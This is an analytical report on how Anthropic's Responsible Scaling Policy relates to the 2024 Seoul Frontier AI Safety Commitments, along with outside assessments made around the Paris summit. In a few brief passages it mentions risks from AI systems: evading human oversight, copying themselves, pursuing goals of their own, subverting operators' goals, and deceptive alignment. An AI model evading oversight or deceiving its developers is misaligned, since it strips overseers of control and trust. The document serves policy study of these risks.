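# Anthropic and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

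## What Anthropic agreed to in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge that Anthropic and fifteen other organisations made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories promised to work out when a severe risk from one of their most capable models would become unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached that point, and to publish the answers before the next summit in a safety framework, a document explaining how a company will assess and limit such risks.

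The Seoul summit was the second in a series. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met virtually on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul the next. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "mini summit". The safety frameworks were due by the third summit, the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris from 10 February 2025.

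Anthropic already had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first documents of this kind to that month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew on all three companies' frameworks. Anthropic was therefore signing up to something partly modelled on its own practice. The UK government's press release on the day of the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, allowed for existing frameworks by stating that companies would publish theirs "where they have not done so already". It was easy for Anthropic to have a document by February 2025, but harder to ensure that it had the right contents and to stick to it.

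The other original signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. The pledge's official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more organisations. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

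### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge from before the additions, contains a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. The pledge covers only "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, this definition could let a model drop out of scope once better ones overtake it.

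Outcome 1 covers risk management and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Paragraph I commits a company to assessing the risks of its models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with results from outside evaluators where appropriate.

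Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is. Because of the qualification about mitigation, a model can have a dangerous ability and still be acceptable if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model is used, or some mixture of these. A company might draw its line at a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or at a probability of mass casualties that it will not accept. Either threshold would qualify, provided it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

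The rest of paragraph II covers how companies choose their thresholds. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and keep the thresholds in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The wording is weaker for these explanations and examples, which companies "should" provide, than for setting thresholds and assessing models against them, which they "will" do. A framework that has thresholds but doesn't explain how they were chosen therefore falls short of paragraph II, but only of a "should" provision.

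Under Paragraph III, companies describe how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risk within the thresholds. Examples include changing a model's behaviour and tightly securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the pledge. It has three steps:

- Companies set out explicit processes for what they will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold.
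- Those processes include going on with development and deployment only if the company assesses that the residual risk, meaning what is left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold.
- "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Because paragraph IV uses the word "develop", a company that kept an intolerably risky model off the market but went on building it would be breaking the commitment. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, gave a narrower description in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying the companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". The paragraph makes no exception for a company whose competitors are pressing ahead with equally risky models, but the company itself assesses the risk.

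Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in the measures in paragraphs I to IV and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards. Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only paragraph VI, which commits companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so. A company that publishes a good framework and then ignores it has therefore not kept the pledge.

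Outcome 3 is transparency. In paragraph VII the companies promise to be open with the public about how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home government, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" weaken this promise considerably, because a company could keep it by stating that outsiders play no part.

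Apart from the numbered paragraphs, the preamble has a list of current "best practices" that the signatories say they will implement:

- red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) by insiders and outsiders
- work toward sharing information
- protection of model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
- incentives for third parties to find and report flaws
- tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images
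- public reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- research on risks to society
- use of frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges

The Paris deadline applied to the safety framework and not to this list.

### How much the wording leaves to the company

The pledge is voluntary. It includes no penalty, complaints procedure or auditor, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a signatory has kept its word. Critics can instead accuse a company publicly, as sixty UK lawmakers did in August 2025. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). A later voluntary pledge, which Anthropic and five other companies made to the White House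 in September 2026, relies on independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies also choose their own thresholds. Under paragraph II, governments give input "as appropriate" but have no veto. Some early press coverage blurred this point; Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, for example, referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds". Separately, on the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds, which they would discuss in France. The UK government reported that they named two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

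That project has not produced a common standard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' own thresholds as ad hoc, "with limited justification". Two companies can therefore both comply with the commitments while tolerating quite different amounts of risk.

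Under the preamble, the organisations' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", because the science is still developing. A company that changes its approach must publicly explain why. On a narrow reading, a company may revise its methods, for example by replacing one kind of threshold with another, but must keep the promises in the eight paragraphs. On a broad reading, the paragraphs are themselves the "approaches", and only the outcomes are fixed. Outcome 1 requires only that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", so the broad reading would let a company drop even the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy, as long as it publicly explained why. The wording supports the broad reading better than one might expect, but that reading fits poorly with the governments' press release, which listed the promise not to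 develop or deploy among its headline points.

The last of these features is the definition of "home government" as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. Anthropic is a San Francisco company (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*), so its home government is that of the United States. Britain co-hosted the summit, announced the pledge and keeps the official text, but the text gives it no special standing over Anthropic. Britain's only possible roles are as one of the "trusted actors" or as a body whose evaluations the US government deems appropriate.

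This mattered in practice in September 2026. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the UK institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute), though comparable American organisations did get access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal. Withholding pre-release access from the UK institute does not appear to break any of the Seoul commitments.

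### First reactions, and an earlier promise

Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. He added, in the UK government press release, that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, called it vital to get international agreement on "red lines" and was glad to see so many parties agree to set them out. In Seoul, however, each company had agreed to set its own red lines, which is different from an international agreement on what they should be. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, called the commitments "an important step forward" and pointed to the company's existing policies, red-teaming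 and outside collaboration.

Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop was less friendly, telling Infosecurity Magazine that the pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises" and complaining that its principles were vague. That is fair to parts of the preamble but less fair to paragraph IV. Zach Stein-Perlman made a more precise criticism the same day in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He read the pledge as a promise to write responsible scaling policies, and thought it close to the best one could hope for. But a company could meet every paragraph without anyone learning whether its thresholds were in the right place or its safeguards were good enough, and few people were checking what the existing policies said.

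There was also reason to doubt the word of the companies, including Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute test their models before release, but three had yet to do so. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, identified the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google DeepMind had given access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful model then available to the public, without first giving the institute a chance to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

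It is unclear whether Anthropic broke a promise. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree to prerelease access at a meeting in May 2023, but that the agreed phrase was "early or priority access" and officials were left trying to work out what it meant. The chair's statement from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Anthropic among the participants and records a general wish to collaborate on testing, but no commitment by any company to hand over a model. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government went further and welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment. Readers of the newsletter debated the question in the comments, and one concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement whose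 spirit the companies violated, but no specific written commitment.

The best argument for the Seoul commitments as a document is that this time the companies' promises are in writing and anyone can read them. Relations with the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, improved in any case. In May 2024 the institute reported "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release, and TIME reported that by January 2025 it had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

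## How Anthropic presented its policy as meeting the commitments

Anthropic linked its policy to the Seoul commitments in two places, and claimed little in either. One is a sentence in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the revision that took effect on 15 October 2024 and was still in force at the Paris deadline. It states that the policy "also helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments and earlier promises to the White House. This wording allows that the commitments may require more than the policy, and Anthropic didn't say which of the eight paragraphs the policy covered or what else was needed. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post from the same day, doesn't mention Seoul.

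Anthropic (2024) also described how it was "meeting and working towards" eight sets of voluntary commitments on a Transparency Hub page dated 19 November 2024. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* put the total at 72 promises over 16 months. Because the sets overlap, Anthropic sorted its activities by theme and listed the related commitments under each one. The Seoul commitments appear under five themes: the RSP, risk identification, risk assessments, information sharing and public reports on its models.

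Readers have to work out for themselves how Anthropic meets a given paragraph, such as paragraph IV. The themes on cybersecurity and technical standards have no Seoul tag, although paragraph III mentions security for unreleased model weights and paragraph V covers technical standards. The page is an index of what Anthropic does, with no real argument that the company has kept the pledge. Anthropic did answer a questionnaire item by item for the G7's code of conduct, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), though when asked how it defines risks, it referred readers back to the hub.

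In one passage on the hub, Anthropic used Seoul's vocabulary, writing that models that reached the RSP's thresholds under existing safeguards "would present intolerable levels of risk". This is the closest Anthropic came to equating its thresholds with those in paragraph II. But it may not have written the passage by November 2024. The archived copy also mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which a later version of the hub dates to February 2025, so someone edited the page after the date shown on it. Anthropic had removed the sentence by August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

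The hub also names the UK AI Safety Institute, its American counterpart and METR as outside organisations that test Anthropic's models. The two institutes have also reported such testing themselves. On 19 November 2024 UK AISI (2024) announced that they had jointly evaluated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. The technical report from US AISI (2024) includes analyses of the model's cyber abilities, its skill at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked. Paragraph I asks companies to consider results from evaluators of this kind.

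### The policy Anthropic already had

When Anthropic signed in May 2024, the first version of the RSP was still in force. In that version, Anthropic (2023) addressed only catastrophic risks, which it defined as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's best model when it wrote the policy, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet reliable enough to be much use to an attacker. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own.

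In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came out on 20 May, the day before the signing, and mentions the coming summit. It restates the policy as five commitments: to identify "Red Line Capabilities" that would be too dangerous under current safeguards, to test for them, to build stronger safeguards and pause if these aren't ready, to extend the policy before moving up a level, and to check that staff carry it out. These cover most of Outcome 1 of the pledge, so signing can't have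 required much that was new. Anthropic also wrote that it had tried to specify test results indicating "an intolerable level of risk when left unmitigated", which is close to the wording of paragraph II.

Anthropic also said in the post that the next version of the policy would be less specific. It argued that very detailed requirements were "unlikely to stand the test of time" where research questions were still open.

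### How the October 2024 policy works

In the October version, an ASL Standard is a set of safeguards and no longer a class of model. Its deployment safeguards protect against misuse by users, and its security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights. All of Anthropic's models were then under the ASL-2 Standard, and a model that reached either of two Capability Thresholds would need stronger safeguards.

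The first threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what these people could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year.

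A model crosses the AI research threshold if it can either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic measures the speed-up in "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in method. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of three. Multiplied together, these make about 35-fold a year. The threshold for the speed-up is two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold. As an early warning, the company also tests whether a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

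Full testing starts when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last model fully tested, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can also order it at any time. The interval used to be three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Commenters on Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a test was due, though they didn't doubt that it meant to test every six months.

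The testers map out how an attacker might use the model and then try to get dangerous help from it. They use a version without safety training, since a model may refuse a request that it is able to fulfill, and give it the tools that a realistic attacker would have. They also forecast how much more capable the model would become with further improvements.

The results go into a Capability Report, in which Anthropic has to make the case that the model is far enough below each threshold. If it can't, it treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This default favors caution, but two of the company's own executives, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the case has been made. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. If the two executives decide to deploy the model, they must share their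 decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they don't need approval from either.

A model over the weapons threshold must meet both the deployment and security halves of the ASL-3 Standard. For deployment, expert red-teamers must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help toward a catastrophe. For security, Anthropic must protect the model's weights well against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but the standard does not require protection against a state that singles out the company. A model over the AI research threshold must meet at least the security half. The same two executives use a Safeguards Report to decide whether the protections are good enough.

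### When a model crosses before the safeguards are ready

Suppose Anthropic is already selling a model and a new round of tests is due. The testers can no longer show that the model is well below the weapons threshold, and the ASL-3 safeguards are months from completion.

Anthropic must then act "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and notify the US government that the model needs stronger protection. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance as ASL-3 but are quicker to put in place. The company might block answers on some subjects, pass biology questions to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If several measures are safe enough, it will pick the one that changes the customer's experience least.

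If interim measures can't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic withdraws the model and replaces it with one below the threshold. If the problem is security, it deletes the weights. It may not train any other model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. Anthropic expected it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

This sequence fits paragraph IV well, and deleting a trained model is more drastic than any step stated in the pledge. One mismatch is that training can resume once ASL-3 security is in place, even if the deployment safeguards don't exist yet, so Anthropic could go on developing a model that it couldn't safely release. That is reasonable for weapons risk, because outsiders can't misuse a model without access to it. It is harder to defend for a model that automates AI research, because such a model could do harm while only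 Anthropic's staff are using it. Anthropic expected to require a further safety case for these models, addressing the risk that they pursue goals of their own, but had not yet worked out the details.

### The policy beside the eight paragraphs

The table compares the October 2024 version of the RSP with the pledge paragraph by paragraph, using AGORA's copy of the pledge. Neither the RSP nor the hub includes such a comparison. The verdicts in the last column are an interpretation of the two texts, and neither Anthropic nor any government has endorsed them.

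| Paragraph | October 2024 policy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Tests at set intervals, including during training; uses outside results when available | Close, except that cyber tests may come after release |
| II. Set thresholds | Thresholds for weapons and AI research; none for cyber operations or ASL-4 | Close for the risks it covers, loose beyond them |
| III. Describe mitigations | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Close, though it sets goals more than specific measures |
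| IV. Act at the threshold; stop if necessary | Interim measures, withdrawal, deletion, pause in training | Close, unless Anthropic uses footnote 18 |
| V. Keep improving | Regular revision; work with other developers on shared practice | Close |
| VI. Adhere and assign responsibility | Named officer, anonymous reporting of breaches, board oversight | Close |
| VII. Be transparent | Public summaries on release; notice to the US government | Fairly close; weaker for unreleased models |
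| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Expert input; yearly outside review of procedure | Close to the letter, which asks for little |

### Risks without a threshold

Paragraph II doesn't list the severe risks that need a threshold, so a company can leave one out without clearly breaking the commitment. Anthropic left out cyber operations. In the first RSP, the general threshold for catastrophic misuse had covered cyberattacks. In the October version, Anthropic promises only "ongoing assessment" of whether models could greatly enhance destructive attacks. It reasoned that nobody yet knew where the threshold should be or what safeguards it should trigger, and that defenders might benefit from the same abilities as attackers. This argument supports a provisional threshold better than it supports having none. The policy also permits cyber testing "pre- or post-deployment", whereas paragraph I calls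 for risk assessment before deployment. In practice, the American institute had examined the cyber abilities of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

Anthropic also dropped its threshold for models that can copy themselves. It turned the threshold into the early-warning test on software tasks because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3. The October policy also has no threshold for evading human oversight, one of the two abilities that governments named in Seoul. It mentions AI systems that subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk.

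The policy also did not define ASL-4, so at the Paris deadline it did not state at what point ASL-3 would stop being enough. Anthropic argued that it couldn't foresee the right safeguards for models far beyond the current ones, and said it would define the next thresholds as they came closer. On paper, Anthropic would have to define the ASL-4 thresholds before their absence mattered, because it had to test any model that needed ASL-3 against them before release. It began to fill this gap in March 2025.

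The policy also gives few of the explanations and examples that companies "should" give under paragraph II. Anthropic credits its choice of thresholds to research reports, experts, forecasters and talks with other companies, but does not mention governments. It admits in a footnote that it is unsure how to choose a specific weapons threshold. It keeps a list of the particular abilities that would worry it, but treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it only with bodies such as the AI safety institutes. This secrecy is allowed under paragraph VII and makes sense because a public list could help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from knowing exactly where the threshold is.

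They can't check it against a fixed test either. The first RSP set the self-copying threshold at 50% success on a set of tasks. In October, Anthropic replaced such tests with a written case that the model is safely below the threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests change often. The old threshold was less firm than it looked, because, as one reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out, the first policy's appendix called the tasks examples and placeholders.

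### Footnote 18

A footnote contains the provision that fits worst with the pledge. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasons that its own model would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

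The first RSP also had an escape clause, but a much narrower one. Anthropic could envisage loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. It would have acted only after consulting governments. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic rejected the argument that its models could acceptably pose a catastrophic risk because other companies' models did. Footnote 18 allows that argument, and an ordinary competitor is enough to trigger the exception.

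Reserving the option in the footnote doesn't break paragraph IV, but using it would be very hard to reconcile with that paragraph, unless one reads the preamble as letting companies rewrite paragraph IV itself. Anthropic might argue that the pledge lets companies define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, and that the factor that counts is how much danger its own model adds. But its weapons threshold compares a model with the world of 2023, precisely so that later AI systems don't shift the baseline. A model that was intolerable without ASL-3 safeguards before a rival's release would be just as dangerous afterward, and paragraph IV makes no exception for rivals.

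### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic promises to notify only the US government when a model needs stronger safeguards than ASL-2. This is in line with the pledge but gives Britain no right to be told. For models it doesn't release publicly, Anthropic expects to share test details with the US government instead of publishing them. Paragraph VII may allow this, but the public might then learn nothing about a powerful model the company uses internally.

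About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review won't consider "substantive outcomes", such as whether a model really was below a threshold. Anthropic's explanation in the policy was that nobody had reviewed an RSP before and that it expected to adjust the list of points to check.

With the new policy, Anthropic published its first review of whether it had followed its own procedures. It admitted to finishing one set of tests three days late, changing some test tasks without updating the policy, leaving out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failing to design the tests in one domain to show the safety margin that the first RSP called for. It judged that all of this posed minimal risk. Publishing the lapses counts in its favour under paragraphs VI and VII. On the missing techniques,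 the company wrote that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. A member of its own stress-testing team wrote in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that it didn't matter. Readers could have learned this only from someone who had looked at the tests themselves, not from a check on procedure.

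Another Anthropic employee argued in the same thread that no third party could yet do a fuller audit, and called the idea "a fabricated option". A commenter from METR conceded that the organisation was short of capacity but thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. For example, METR could have reviewed a company's test plans or placed an employee inside the company to observe, with far less work than a full evaluation.

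## What outside assessors found around the Paris deadline

The Seoul commitments gave no government the job of checking whether companies had kept them, and the pledge's official page doesn't include grades for the companies. The Paris summit did little to fill the gap. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and investment. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, presentations on the companies' safety frameworks took place offsite in hotels around Paris, hastily arranged by participating organisations.

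Nonprofits did the checking. METR counted the published frameworks, the Midas Project graded companies against the pledge, and others judged the quality of Anthropic's policy but not whether it met the pledge.

### Who had published

METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR had twelve frameworks to compare, with new ones from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Magic and Nvidia had joined the pledge after Seoul, so only ten of the original sixteen signatories were on the list. xAI's framework was still a draft, and the copy METR linked to is dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline.

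The six missing signatories were Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu.ai, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, lists both separately from the twelve. Totals therefore vary with what each assessor counts as a safety framework.

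Anthropic qualified for METR's list because it had published its RSP eight months before it signed the pledge. But METR states that its indexing of companies' policies "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance".

METR also recorded which of nine components each framework contained, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Anthropic's had all nine, as did those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR had drawn up the components from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had in common, so those three were almost certain to have them all. METR also counted a component as present however well or badly the framework covered it. And METR quoted a version of the RSP with a second weapons threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, so the comparison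 doesn't quite describe the policy in force at the deadline.

METR's table is more useful for finding gaps. In March 2025, only seven of the twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting development, which paragraph IV requires. Those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI did not. METR listed two risks for Anthropic's framework, weapons and automated AI research, while the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also covered cyberattacks.

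In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still had twelve companies on its list. It now credited Nvidia with setting conditions for halting development, but not Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI.

### Grades against the pledge

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, assessed all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the tracker on the forum LessWrong, under the username tylerjohnston, on the opening day of the Paris summit. In a press release on 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and that six organisations had an F. It also reported that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge.

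That leaves six companies that had fulfilled every component, though the Midas Project didn't name them in the release. Anthropic seems likely to be one of them, but its B- doesn't confirm this because the grades combine compliance with quality. Johnston said they reflected "the quality of the commitments as written" and, where there was evidence, how well companies had carried them out. A company could therefore fulfill every component with a mediocre policy, or earn a respectable grade for a strong policy that left something out. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds, which paragraph II covers, were "vague and non-comprehensive" across all the companies.

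*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives a more detailed breakdown based on the same Midas Project tracker. The ITU reported that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. Because of their shared source, these figures don't independently confirm the Midas Project's findings. The ITU didn't say which firms were in which group.

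Assessors disagreed about Meta. METR credited its framework with eight of the nine components, including conditions for halting both deployment and development, but the Midas Project put Meta among the companies that had fallen short. A comment Johnston wrote shortly before the summit may help explain why. Meta had promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which Johnston took to mean that Meta would do it if it was in Meta's interest. Google had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether policies with disclaimers like these really fulfilled a commitment, and whether the Seoul text allowed companies to abandon promises when others were doing worse.

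Paragraph IV contains no such permission, which is a problem for Anthropic too, although Johnston's comment was about Meta and Google. Under footnote 18 of the October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. This is narrower than Google's disclaimer, which left open whether Google would adopt the protections at all. Anthropic's safeguards apply until the company changes them. The footnote is also attached to the rule on amending the policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, so using it would presumably require the board's approval and a public notice before the change took effect.

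Johnston did mention that Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards and described them as non-binding. Johnston thought Meta and Google should label their promises the same way if those were also non-binding.

The tracker is the work of one small organisation, and Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take". The Midas Project was also generous to Anthropic in at least one passage of its press release. It credited "many companies", including Anthropic, with specifically addressing cyber misuse and deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developer's aims), but Anthropic's October 2024 policy had no threshold for either.

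Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy and received the tracker's highest grade, but that grade was only a B- because the policy fell short of what the Midas Project thought a good one would look like. Anthropic also had limited competition for the top grade, since about six of the other fifteen companies had produced little or nothing that METR would count. Johnston was disappointed with the whole field, seeing little sign that companies were competing to be safest and finding that their policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

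### Was the October 2024 policy a step backwards?

The sharpest criticism of the policy that Anthropic brought to Paris came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and was four months old by then. SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions, for example by dropping the 50% test score for self-copying. Readers debated the criticism in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman's post about the revision.

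He saw the same change in the safeguards. Anthropic had moved from listing measures to stating objectives and showing later that it had met them, which he summed up as "trust us to handle it appropriately". He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. He worried that the extra discretion would make it easier to put growth before safety as competition intensified.

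Anthropic described the revision as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It had concluded, partly from small lapses in its first year under the policy, that the policy needed more room for judgement. In one of these lapses, it finished a round of tests three days late, having used the extra days to improve them.

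That episode supports both sides. A rule that pushes a company to rush its tests to meet a date isn't a very good rule. But anyone could recognise the delay as a breach because the rule set a date. A policy that relies more on judgement will produce fewer lapses of this kind to report, whether or not the company is being more careful.

One commenter in the thread answered SaferAI's criticisms one at a time and accepted about half of them. The commenter agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the self-copying threshold it replaced, and that the deployment standard was somewhat weaker. But they thought the weapons threshold had barely changed and the security standard was no weaker than before. They conceded that the new policy was vaguer overall, but said the old one had never been very precise.

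One part of the AI research threshold calls for two years of progress in one. Stein-Perlman calculated in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that if computation kept growing at its usual rate, methods would have to improve 2.7 times as fast as normal to meet it, not just twice as fast. Better methods normally supply a factor of 8.4 a year, and they would have to supply about 290 to account for all the extra progress. He also pointed out that by the time anyone observed a 1,000-fold gain over the past year, the current pace would be faster still. Anthropic's threshold partly addresses this, because a projected gain also counts.

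Anthropic's original ASL-3 security measures included sweeping its premises for intruders, requiring more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, and limiting how many queries each set of credentials could make. In October it replaced such measures with a description of which attackers its defences had to stop and how it would test those defences. It also expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and related work. One critic in the *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thread complained that the new version was closer to a discussion of security themes than a firm commitment. The staffing figure was not demanding either, since Anthropic had said in May that about 8% of its employees already did such work.

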